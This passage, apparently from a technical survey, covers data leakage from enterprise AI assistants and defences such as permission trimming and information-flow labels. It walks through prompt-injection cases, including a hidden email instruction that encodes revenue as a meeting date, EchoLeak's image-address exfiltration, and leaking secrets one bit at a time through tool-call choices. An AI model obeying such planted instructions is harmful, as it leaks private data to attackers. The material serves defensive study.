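One remedy is for the assistant to search only texts that every member of the chat is allowed to read. Dana's assistant would then find the leave policy but not the other two texts, which is the right result for her question. But chat membership changes, and someone who joins next month may be able to scroll back to an answer that was safe when the assistant posted it.

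Answers can also reach the wrong person through storage. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways data from one context can surface in another: faulty cache keys, reuse of stale context, and shared pools of memory. A cache saves finished answers so the system doesn't have to compute them again. If it stores them by the wording of the question alone, another employee who asks the same question as Hugo could get the salary answer meant for him. The system checked Hugo's permissions correctly, but it never checks the second employee's.

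The intersection rule is also stricter than ordinary office practice. Dana may forward Eve's email to Hugo whenever she thinks he should see it, but no access control list records that permission. In other cases the rule is too lax, because the assistant should not mention some things even when everyone involved has the right to read them.

#### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity addresses both problems. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. A norm has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as confidentiality or consent. Changing any one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

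Suppose Dana asks her assistant to move a meeting with a supplier. Her calendar shows a hospital appointment at that time, and the assistant tells the supplier she will be in hospital. The message passes an access check because Dana is allowed to read her calendar and write to the supplier, and she asked for the message. But the supplier needed only a new date. It would be proper to include the same fact in a sick leave request to Hugo in HR. The two messages have the same sender, subject and type of information, but different recipients and purposes.

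An event can be a scope violation even if the information flow is appropriate under contextual integrity, and vice versa. If Eve's email brings the salary figures into an answer that only Dana sees, the flow to Dana is appropriate, but Eve's influence makes the event a scope violation. The message to the supplier is an improper flow but not a scope violation, because no outsider caused it. To prevent both, a company has to control who influences an answer as well as who receives it.

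Tests of contextual privacy measure whether a model can apply such norms while doing useful work. The product-offer experiment by Dong and colleagues is one, but it provides little evidence about what models disclose unprompted, because most of its sessions included a memo with a request for the details and the published rates do not separate these sessions from the rest. A fair test of unprompted disclosure would use only honest requests and also score the finished task, because a model that withheld everything would never leak but would be useless to Dana.

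The larger difficulty is that norms are harder to look up than permissions. The system can check who may open a file, but it usually has no record of why Dana entered the appointment or whom she would want to tell. It has to either leave that judgement to the model or ask Dana, who won't want to be asked before every message.

#### Permitted facts that add up to a restricted one

Sometimes no single document contains the sensitive fact. Suppose Dana is allowed to see her department's total monthly pay but not anyone's salary. The total was $48,000 in March and $43,500 in April, and a staff list that every employee can read shows that one person left in between. If nobody else's pay changed, that person earned $4,500 a month. All three documents pass their permission checks, but an assistant that combines them to answer Dana's question would reveal a salary she has no right to know.

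People who run statistical databases have long called this the inference problem, and Dana could do the subtraction herself. An assistant makes it easier because it searches every file she is allowed to open and can combine the three facts when answering an innocent question about why costs fell. The intersection rule does not help, because Dana is allowed to read each document. To block the answer, someone would have to foresee the combination and restrict one of its parts, or check the finished answer for facts that no source states outright.

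#### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

In early 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot had been summarising emails labelled confidential, even though the affected companies had set policies to keep such emails away from it. The fault affected messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft attributed it to a code error and began rolling out a fix in February.

This was an ordinary access-control fault, which a programmer can find and correct. The companies had set a stricter limit on the assistant than on its user, and the software failed to enforce it. It was not a scope violation, because the only text that influenced the summary was the user's own question, and the summary went to that same user, who could already read the emails. It was not a confused deputy either, because nobody obtained data through the assistant that they had no right to open.

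The fault could still have made a scope violation worse. A policy that keeps confidential mail out of the model's context protects that mail even if the model obeys everything Eve writes. While the fault lasted, drafts and sent messages that the company believed were protected could have entered the same context as a stranger's email.

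## Permission checks when documents are retrieved

A model can't reveal a document that never enters its context, even if it follows every instruction in untrusted text. The most common way to keep documents out is permission trimming, which removes search results that the user isn't allowed to read. Any assistant that serves several people or companies from one index needs it. *Securing the Agent* (2026) reports that search without such a check exposed one customer's data to another in 98–100% of probes.

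### From access list to search result

In its usual form, trimming has five steps:

1. An indexing program copies each file's access list and attaches it to every chunk of that file. The chunks of the salary file get a list with two names, Dana and Hugo.
2. When Dana asks a question, the assistant takes her identity from her sign-in and looks up her groups and roles. It must not take her identity from the question, since anyone can type "I am Hugo".
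3. The search discards the chunks she may not read, either before or after it ranks them by similarity.
4. The assistant puts the best remaining chunks into the context.
5. When somebody changes a file's permissions, the indexing program updates the copied lists.

The permissions can follow different kinds of rules. Role-based rules grant access by job. Attribute-based rules compare properties of the user, the document and the circumstances, for example by letting managers open files from their own region during an audit. Relationship-based rules follow links between people and things, so Dana may read a file if she belongs to the team that owns its folder.

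A system can also leave the rules in a separate service and consult it during each search. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation of one such service, describes two ways to do this. The assistant can check whether Dana may view each candidate document, or request the list of documents she may read and keep only the candidates on it. Either way, ordinary code makes the decision. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that authorization must stay deterministic and outside the language model, although a model can help people write and review the rules.

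### Filtering before or after the ranking

Filtering after the ranking is easy to add to an existing search, but it can lose results. Suppose the search fetches the 20 chunks nearest to Dana's question and then removes the forbidden ones. If she may read 5% of the company's chunks, and her rights are unrelated to the subject of her question, the chance that nothing remains is

(1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 36%

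She would then get no answer, even if a useful chunk that she is allowed to read was in 21st place. Filtering first gives all 20 places to chunks she is allowed to read, but it can make the search miss good matches. Large vector indexes save time by stepping between neighbouring vectors instead of comparing the question with every one, and a filter that removes most of the vectors can interrupt those paths.

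*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) compared several arrangements on 10,000 synthetic histories of group conversations. An assistant had to recall facts for whoever was present, while similar facts about other people competed for the five places in the context. The table shows how often a forbidden fact reached the context, and what share of the relevant, permitted evidence the search found with eight competing facts.

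| Arrangement | Contexts with a forbidden fact | Permitted evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| No permission check | 82% | 67.4% |
| Separate memory for each conversation | 0% | 74.0% |
| Filter after ranking | 0% | 97.2% |
| Filter before ranking | 0% | 97.2% |

The late filter lost nothing here because it had 20 candidates, and the eight competing facts could not fill all 20 places. An index in which Dana may read only 5% of the chunks would be a harder test. The search without a check also found less of the permitted evidence because forbidden facts took up places in the context, so permission checks can improve answers as well as protect data.

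*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of protections for RAG, reports Namboothiri's finding that fetching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. The late filter in the table exposed none. The results probably differ because Namboothiri counted text that the system had fetched before the check, while the table counts only text that reached the model. Text fetched before the check can still end up in a log or pass through another program.

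Filtering results after a search can also leak information about the documents removed. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) studied databases that run a query over all the data and then hide the forbidden results. The query may take slightly longer when hidden rows match, and a text search may score visible documents differently because of words in hidden ones. By combining many queries, they reconstructed whole hidden rows in one widely used database and recovered terms from hidden documents in two search engines. The attacker must be a legitimate user who can choose queries and observe the responses closely, so the danger comes more from a curious colleague than from an outside eavesdropper.

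### Enforcing the rule in the database

Developers can write the permission filter into each tool that queries the data, but they may forget it in some places. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) puts the number of such places on the order of nm for n tools and m tables, or about a thousand for twenty tools and fifty tables. If a filter is missing, the tool returns somebody else's rows without an error message.

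Row-level security puts the rule in the database, which applies it to every query from an ordinary account, whichever tool sent the query. On a database without this feature, administrators can create filtered views of the tables and give the assistant's account access only to the views, so a query sent directly to the tables fails. *The Stochastic Deputy* notes that this requires changing the production database, which many teams cannot do without approval. The protection also depends on which account the assistant uses. In the Supabase attack, an agent used a role exempt from every row-level rule.

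In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) divided 50,000 documents among 20 tenants, meaning customers who share a system. A system that searched by similarity and applied its permission filter in application code leaked data between tenants in two of 1,000 queries (0.2%). There were no leaks when the database enforced permissions, and *Protection Is Not One Event* credits that enforcement with the reduction. The two leaks came from simulated filter bugs, so the 0.2% rate does not estimate how often real systems leak. Zero leaks in 1,000 queries is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, by the usual rule of thumb.

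The argument for the database therefore rests on its design, which the published example does not fully follow. Budigi and Sirigiri write that nobody can forget the filter, but their query itself specifies the tenant and the permitted users, so a programmer writing another query could leave those conditions out. A row-level policy would apply those conditions to both queries.

A user may also have access to only some of the data needed to answer a database question. For example, Dana may ask what her department cost last month when she is allowed to see its invoices but not its salaries. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates the checks by entity, business area and field, and lets the system refuse, answer from the permitted data with an explanation, or ask for a narrower question. Without the explanation, a total that leaves out salaries would be wrong.

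Some systems retrieve documents through a graph, starting with those that match a question and following links to related ones. Checking permissions on the starting documents doesn't cover the linked ones. Xu and colleagues describe a defence called Retrieval Pivot that therefore checks authorization at every step. Such checks also depend on accurate permission records. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that defences for this kind of retrieval remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the documents' labels were randomly corrupted.

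In the survey's own experiment, the permission filter worked on a collection of 192 documents when all the labels were present. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as permitted, models copied protected passages word for word in 9.4–12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled documents as forbidden would stop this, but users would lose access to the harmless ones until somebody labelled them.

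### Asking a model to decide

Access lists take a lot of work to maintain, and some companies would prefer to describe in ordinary language who may know what. A program can then classify each question or document by its meaning. One such filter for confidential company questions, which the survey attributes to Byun and colleagues, had a recall of 74.35% when the questions omitted project names, so it missed about a quarter of the confidential ones. People in an office often leave out the project's name and say "the merger" instead.

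*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check both the question and the answer against a description of the user's role. Real company data was not available for publication, so the tests used 603 spells from Dungeons & Dragons, where wizards and clerics are allowed to learn different spells. The correct decision was to block 261 of the 389 test questions and answer the other 128, so blocking every question would have been right 67% of the time. The best of four small models made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a conventional filter that matched role names exactly.

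The published precision and recall imply that the model let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions and refused about 36 of the 128 permitted ones. The conventional filter let through about five and refused about 32. Some of the filter's errors arose because the model that wrote the answers sometimes used its existing knowledge of the game to describe a spell that the filter had withheld. It could hardly do this with a private salary file. Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining gap could be a security weakness where the data is highly sensitive.

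*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) shows the trade-off between leaks and needless refusals more clearly. The researchers added four roles, from full access to very little, to Spider and BIRD, two large collections of questions about databases. A model received the question, the role and the policy, and had to write a database query or refuse. In a two-step version, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. The researchers also fine-tuned models on examples from Spider.

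| Model and method | Collection | Forbidden requests it allowed | Refusals that were needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1, one step with examples | Spider | 43.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one step | Spider | 29.2% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, two steps | Spider | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one step | Spider | 8.1% | 24.1% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | Spider | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | BIRD | 19.3% | 43.8% |

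LLaMA almost never refused a permitted request, but it allowed more than two-fifths of the forbidden ones. DeepSeek allowed far fewer forbidden requests, but nearly a quarter of its refusals were mistakes. Fine-tuning gave the best balance between these two errors on the collection that supplied the training examples, but it did much worse on the other collection.

Longer policies made every method less reliable. Klisura and colleagues combine precision P and recall R into one score, F₁ = 2PR / (P + R). For the two-step system on BIRD, this score fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones. The models tested are small or old by late 2026, and current ones would probably do better. But the study's correct answers came from a deterministic program that compared the tables and columns in each query with the role's permissions. Where rules are that precise, a company can use such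 a program and has no reason to accept a model's errors.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's internal activations according to the user's permission level, so that the model gives less detail to people with fewer rights. On a collection of medical-system documents, 0.0–2.5% of the answers still contained restricted information. That rate is low for a learned method, but a file that has been removed from the search results cannot leak in this way at all.

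### Failures that a correct check allows

Copied permissions go out of date. If Hugo removes Dana from the salary file at ten in the morning and the indexing program runs at midnight, the search will still treat her as a permitted reader for 14 hours. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of only 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's record and updating its vector, but they used a small benchmark where one update directly followed the other. Checking the original permissions again just before the text enters the context closes most of the gap. Liu requires a check for every call to the model, including retries.

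Deletion can be incomplete too. Many vector databases mark a deleted vector as unavailable but keep it in the index. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites research showing that until the company rebuilds the index, someone with access to it can reconstruct text from these vectors.

Over-sharing is harder to fix because the recorded permissions are too generous. A new file usually inherits the permissions of its folder. Suppose somebody opened a folder to the whole company years ago to distribute a form, and a colleague later saved a pay review in it. The mistake did little harm while nobody knew where to look. An assistant searches by meaning, so an employee who asks about pay may receive the review without knowing that the folder exists. Trimming lets the file through because the recorded permissions allow it. Over-sharing also helps outside attackers, because Eve could obtain the review through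 any employee's assistant, without targeting Dana or Hugo.

A cache can undo a correct permission check, as with Hugo's salary answer, unless it stores answers by the reader's permissions as well as by the question. Storing them this way means the system can reuse fewer answers.

Trimming also allows combinations of permitted documents that reveal a restricted fact, such as the two payroll totals and the staff list that gave away one person's salary. Checking the wording of the answer is a weak remedy. In the survey's experiment, a filter removed every passage that repeated eight or more consecutive words from a protected source. An attacker who could ask three questions and adapt them to the replies still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. The attacker recovered 3.3% after one question, so a single-question test would have greatly overstated the filter's protection.

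Trimming has no effect on information that a company has trained into a model. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a 2025 position paper from Microsoft by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, proposes that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to train it. Under this rule, a model trained on many documents has few permitted users, and a model for the whole company can be trained only on documents that everyone may read. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning service uses a version of this rule. It looks for groups of documents and employees in which every employee may read every document.

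### Why perfect trimming does not stop Eve

Suppose a company has solved all of these problems, and Dana asks her question about leave. With R(d) again standing for the people who may read document d, trimming keeps d whenever

Dana ∈ R(d)

This is true of both the salary file and Eve's email. If the email then makes the model send her the salaries, that is a scope violation because Eve ∉ R(salary file). Trimming never tests this condition, so even perfect trimming is not enough to prevent the violation.

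Trimming still limits the damage, since Eve can obtain only what Dana may read. But *Protection Is Not One Event* points out that preventing unauthorized retrieval does not determine what happens when the user is authorized. The survey is concerned with subscribers who copy a licensed collection, whereas here the authorized user, Dana, is the victim. Only 16 of the survey's 118 studies model an authorized user as the attacker.

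### Keeping outside text and private data apart

An obvious fix is to search internal and external text separately. For the leave question, the assistant would search only company documents, so Eve's email would never be in the same context as the salary file. This is a sensible default for questions about internal matters, but it works only if the assistant also keeps the two sets of results in separate contexts. Internal documents can also contain outsiders' words, because employees paste customers' complaints into reports and upload files they have received. The Slack attack came from a colleague and would have passed as internal text.

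Separation also prevents useful combinations of information. In Liu's experiment, separate memories retrieved 74.0% of the permitted evidence, compared with 97.2% for a shared memory with permission checks. The experiment separated conversations from one another, not internal text from external text, but in both cases the assistant cannot use permitted information because it is in another store. A more elaborate design gives the external text to a separate model and restricts what that model can pass on.

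Bhatt and colleagues propose a more selective fix, which extends the rule for group chats to every interaction, so that everyone involved must have the right to read each document the assistant uses. In their example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the email to look up a project's revenue and propose the matching date. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. It finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends the draft. A filter that looks for financial figures would also miss the leak. Under the proposed rule, the revenue document would stay out of the context because Bob has no right to read it, unless Alice explicitly agreed to use it.

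The rule works here because Bob will receive the reply. In EchoLeak, the victim was alone with Copilot and the attacker had only written an email that the search retrieved, so a rule about participants would have let everything through. Liu's rule has the same limit, since it admits every stored item when the owner is the only viewer. He excludes general defence against prompt injection from its scope.

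To stop Eve, the rule has to cover authors as well. Let A(t) be the set of people who could have written text t. For any two texts t and d in the same context, the system would require

A(t) ⊆ R(d)

Two texts may share a context only if everyone who could have written either one has the right to read the other. If the authorship records are correct and the system repeats the check whenever a tool adds text, retrieved text cannot cause a scope violation involving the documents in that context, because every author has the right to read all of them. The check would not stop SearchLeak, because the product recorded the attacker's words as the user's own question.

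Even in Dana's small example, each of the three texts would need its own context. Eve may read neither the leave policy nor the salary file, so her email cannot appear with either. The policy and the salary file cannot appear together because anyone in HR could have written the policy, and Hugo is the only person in HR who may read the salaries. The system would also have to choose carefully which texts to drop. If it kept the best match and removed whatever conflicted with it, Eve could block answers about leave by sending an email that ranked above the policy.

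Dropping Eve's email does no harm when Dana asks about leave, but the rule is a serious obstacle when her task concerns the outside text itself. Her assistant could not check a supplier's invoice against an internal purchase order, or assess a job application using the company's private interview notes. An assistant could not handle even an honest version of Bob's request, because suggesting a meeting day requires Alice's calendar, which Bob may not read.

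Asking the user for consent can restore some of this protection. Alice would have to approve the source as well as the finished draft, because "7 May" doesn't show where the date came from. A question such as "Use the revenue report to answer Bob?" would expose the attack, while "Use your calendar to answer Bob?" would be easy to approve. But an assistant that handles dozens of outside emails a day would ask such questions constantly, and people who nearly always answer yes soon stop reading them.

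A company can avoid some of the questions by preparing information for release. If it keeps each customer's prices in a separate record that the customer may read, the assistant can answer a price enquiry without opening the full list. This works for routine enquiries, but for an unusual one somebody would have to anticipate which facts the reply needs and put them in a separate record before the email arrives.

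## Labels that follow the data

Keeping Eve's email and the salary file in separate contexts would prevent a scope violation, but an assistant often needs an outsider's text and private data together. Information-flow control (IFC) lets the assistant use both but restricts what it can do with the result. The system labels each piece of data, gives everything derived from it a label at least as strict, and checks the label before the assistant sends data out or takes an action.

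### From military secrecy to the lattice

IFC grew out of research on military computers. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), a report for the US Air Force, set out a mathematical model that precisely defined security and compromise. Bell and LaPadula's rule against writing to a lower security level matters most for an assistant, because it still restricts a program that has properly read a secret. Permission trimming has no such rule, because it checks only what the assistant reads.

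Biba's model of 1977 does the same for trustworthiness. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, apply both models to AI agents. Under their rule, information may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s)

Here C is the level of secrecy, I is the level of trust, and ⊑ means "at or below". The destination must have clearance for the secret, and the source must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires.

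In 1976 Dorothy Denning gave such rules a common mathematical form. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) presents her axioms as the theoretical foundation of this family of models. Denning's model has a set of security classes, a relation that determines which classes may flow into which, and an operator that gives the class of combined data. If the classes form a lattice, any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both.

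### The label on Dana's answer

For an office assistant, sets of people are more useful than levels such as "secret". Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each text with the people who may read it and the people who could have written it. When the assistant combines texts x and y, the join is

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

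Only someone who may read both texts may read the combination, and anyone who could have written either text could have influenced it. For Dana's question, the calculation gives:

| Text | Who may read it | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Salary file | Dana and Hugo | Hugo |
| Eve's email | Dana and Eve | Eve |
| Anything derived from both | Dana | Hugo and Eve |

Eve is an outsider, so the company treats the derived text as untrusted. The assistant can show it to Dana, because she is the only permitted reader and displaying an answer does not require trusted input. A message to Eve fails both checks, because she is not a permitted reader and untrusted text should not control sending a message. Replacing the salary file with the leave policy would not help Eve, since Dana is the only employee who received Eve's email.

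Labels let the assistant compare a supplier's offer with Dana's budget and show her the result, but they stop it from sending the result to the supplier. A literal ban on relating outside text to private data would block the comparison itself. Labels are more useful than a ban but also weaker, because they prevent the leak while still leaving Eve some influence over what Dana reads. If Eve's email leads the assistant to quote the salary file to Dana, a scope violation has occurred even though both checks pass.

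The calculation also depends on a complete list of recipients. A system that listed Dana as the only recipient would have approved EchoLeak's answer, overlooking the server behind the image address. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default but note that a system can check them too. Girrens and Wang treat the screen as a destination with its own limits and replace any forbidden item with a redaction mark. Neither approach would stop EchoLeak unless the system also treated an image address as an outgoing message.

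### How an agent tracks labels

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built the calculation into FIDES, software that runs an agent's loop. It works as follows:

1. The system prompt and the user's question enter the context as trusted and public, unless the developer chooses other labels.
2. When a tool returns data, the data arrives with a label. The label of the context becomes the join of its old label and the new one.
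3. The model's response inherits the label of the whole context, because the system cannot tell which parts the model used.
4. If the response is a tool call, ordinary code compares its label with the policy for that tool, and a call that fails does not run.
5. If the call runs, its result receives the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the data that the tool read.

The paper gives two basic policies. The integrity policy permits a consequential action, such as sending mail or paying a bill, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy applies to any call that sends data out. If R is the set of people who will receive the data and S is the set of people who may read it, the call needs

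R ⊆ S

The confidentiality policy alone does not stop prompt injection. It would prevent an email from Eve from making the assistant send Eve the salary figures, but the email could still make the assistant delete Dana's files, because deleting files sends no data to anyone.

The integrity policy alone is a form of robust declassification, which lets a program release secrets as long as an attacker cannot influence the release. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send a salary figure to the company's auditor, who is not on the file's access list. No outsider's text is in the context, so the system can assume that the release is intentional and allow it. Enforcing both policies would block Dana's message as well as Eve's attack, so Dana would need some way to grant exceptions.

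### Using text that the planner has not read

In the loop described so far, a single outside email makes the whole context untrusted, which blocks every consequential tool. FIDES avoids this by hiding some text from the planner, the model that plans the actions. If part of a tool's result has a stricter label than the context, the system stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the context's label doesn't change.

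The planner can still use the variable as an argument. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send her three latest emails to Hugo. The planner requests the emails, receives variable names in place of their contents, and puts those names in a message. The system inserts the stored text just before sending it. A policy can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body. The confidentiality check still applies, so Dana would first have to add Hugo to the permitted readers of Eve's email. Any instructions in Eve's email would then reach Hugo as text without passing through the planner.

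A model has to read the emails to summarize them. FIDES gives this job to a second model that has no tools, known as the dual-model pattern, and stores the summary in another variable. The summary inherits the emails' labels. An email could still make the second model write an empty summary, as Costa and colleagues point out, but it could not make the planner call another tool.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the text. If Dana asks the assistant to add any meeting requests to her calendar, the next step depends on whether the text contains one. The planner can ask the second model a yes-or-no question, and software enforces the answer's format. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, and a choice among k options at most log₂ k bits, while free text has no such limit. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can let the planner act on an untrusted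 "yes" but not on an untrusted paragraph. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the meeting's details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) let the second model keep its tools. In their system, ELBA, the agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it can have. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it calls a forbidden function. For information flow, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that raises a program's label whenever the program reads data and checks that label whenever the program writes.

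An ELBA agent can hand Eve's email to a sub-agent. Once the sub-agent reads the email, it has only the privileges appropriate to the email's source, which is the rule David C repeated. That rule is too strict for a whole assistant, but ELBA applies it only to the sub-agent, which can still use any tool its lower privileges allow. The main agent receives a sealed result and keeps its own privileges unless it looks inside.

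### What an outsider can learn from the agent's choices

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the company's data that differ only in their secrets, so an outsider cannot tell them apart. Let g be the effect of one particular sequence of tool calls. If ≈ means "indistinguishable to the outsider", explicit secrecy requires

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

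Therefore, no tool call can copy a secret into something the outsider may see. However, the guarantee does not cover what the agent's choice of which tools to call, and in what order, can reveal. Suppose a tool that takes no arguments refreshes a supplier's public price list, and the assistant calls it only if Dana's salary is above a certain amount. The request contains no private data, but the supplier learns one bit about the salary from whether the request arrives. A six-digit login code contains about 19.9 bits, so 20 such choices could reveal it. The proof also assumes that the model is deterministic and does not account for clues such as the timing of requests.

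Noninterference, which forbids secrets from affecting public output at all, would close this gap. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything confidential could make almost no calls with publicly visible effects. Web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, involve the same compromise.

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, covers more of these choices. Its model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, in a small language with only six kinds of step, and a checker goes through the plan. If the plan contains a condition, every step in both branches inherits the label of the data the condition tests. The checker would therefore reject a request to the supplier if the request depended on Dana's salary.

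SPA also keeps labels from one question to the next. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, but an attacker has changed the account number on it. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. Paying it as written sends the money to the attacker, so the attack needs no hidden instruction. SPA stores Monday's result with its labels, shows Tuesday's planner only a description of it, and restores the labels when the plan retrieves the number. The number is still untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted account number blocks the payment, whether or not the invoice was altered.

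### What enforcement costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a workplace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals, and it places the attacks in data the agent reads. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both old models by late 2026.

No attacks succeeded when suitable policies were enforced. With GPT-4o and the policies off, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. The basic planner also stopped every attack once it tracked labels and enforced the policies, so variables were not necessary for security. In GPT-4o runs without attacks, variables let the agent complete more tasks under the same policies.

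| Planner | Policies | Workplace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner, and 16 points more when both used o1. Travel tasks were the exception with GPT-4o. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaves, so the policies did not hinder the basic planner. GPT-4o also often handled variables badly. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

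It is less clear how much performance the agent loses from hiding text alone, without the policies. The paper's introduction reports a loss of 6.3% with policy checks off but does not name the model. The table shows a loss of 23.7 points for GPT-4o, so the smaller figure may come from o1. A company with no protection would also want to know that moving from an unprotected basic planner to FIDES with policies reduced GPT-4o's completion rate from 84.3% to 50.0%. Some of that loss is intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

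The 2026 systems also complete many fewer tasks when they enforce labels. The SPA rates below come from runs without an attack, and the ELBA rates come from runs under attack.

| System and test | Completed, checks off | Completed, checks on | Attacks successful, checks off | Attacks successful, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA, single questions | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SPA, linked questions | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
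| ELBA, Slack tasks, four models | 67.2–75.9% | 40.0–47.8% | 15.5–42.2% | 0% |

Labels made little measurable difference to SPA's security because its planner never reads tool results. On single questions, they prevented four successful attacks in 949 runs, all in banking, and lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. About half of all runs ended at the label check, usually because a plan passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input. The 0.2% in the linked test probably overstates the risk, since it amounts to about two runs, and AgentDojo counted two runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plans. As Girrens and Wang acknowledge, the test was also weak for stored data because AgentDojo's attacks are not designed to wait for a later question.

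Zhou and colleagues found that every model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted AgentDojo's ordinary attacks in all 105 combinations of task and attack, even without policies. They therefore simulated total failure by replacing a sub-agent's instructions with the attacker's text. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, but none of the 735 attempts per model succeeded with them. The design guarantees this result for any model, provided that the policies are right. Without an attack, ELBA with policies finished 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL, an earlier system that fixes its plan before reading outside data. ELBA took about three times as long.

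### Label creep

Joins can only make labels stricter. Each new text can remove readers from the context's label and add possible writers, and the basic calculation never reverses either change. Label creep is the build-up of these restrictions until almost nothing is permitted.

Suppose a colleague has an 80% chance of being allowed to read any given document that Dana can read. If the assistant draws on ten such documents, and the chances are independent, the colleague has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of being allowed to read the answer. Similarly, if outsiders wrote 5% of the chunks in the index, a random set of ten contains at least one of theirs about 40% of the time. An answer drawn from a set like that counts as untrusted, even if the model ignored the outsider's chunk.

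One remedy is to drop the labels of texts that the model did not use. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response can have a more permissive label because the other messages are no longer in the model's context. The method requires an extra analysis and a second response.

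In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the second response by measuring attention, the mechanism through which a transformer moves information between tokens. They prove that a small change in an input can affect the output only through later tokens that attend to it. But models attend at least slightly to every input, often attend to text they do not use, and can base a decision on text that receives little attention. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use. It sets its threshold so that it misses no more than a chosen share of the inputs that mattered.

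The researchers tested Sightline on model calls reconstructed from 2,103 families of open-source projects. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs did not affect the output. With the threshold set for a 1% miss rate, Sightline correctly dropped 43.9–65.6% of these, depending on the model, or only about 5–9% of all inputs. Better tracing could not have removed most of the labels in these calls, because most inputs did affect the output.

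In a test with an AgentDojo agent under attack, Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep and missed 3.9% of the inputs that mattered. An integrity policy using its labels stopped all 34 tool calls that would have carried out an attack. Because there were so few calls, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%, by the usual rule of thumb. The method takes a fraction of a second per call, and a smaller open model can estimate which inputs a closed commercial model used.

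Dropping a label based on attention replaces a strict check with a statistical one. The guarantee on misses assumes that new calls resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker has a reason to break that assumption by writing text that affects the output but receives an unusual pattern of attention. Xu and colleagues prove that an input can determine the output even when it receives little attention, but they did not test Sightline against attackers who adapted to it.

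### Deciding what may leave

A company can also accept strict labels and review the individual releases they block. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built FlowSeal, which does this for personal assistants. They studied outsiders who obtain private facts through ordinary conversation rather than injected instructions, for example by presenting disclosure as part of shared work. One existing defence told the model to verify a requester's identity and obtain consent before sharing, but the model still leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items because it did not recognise the shared work as a request for information.

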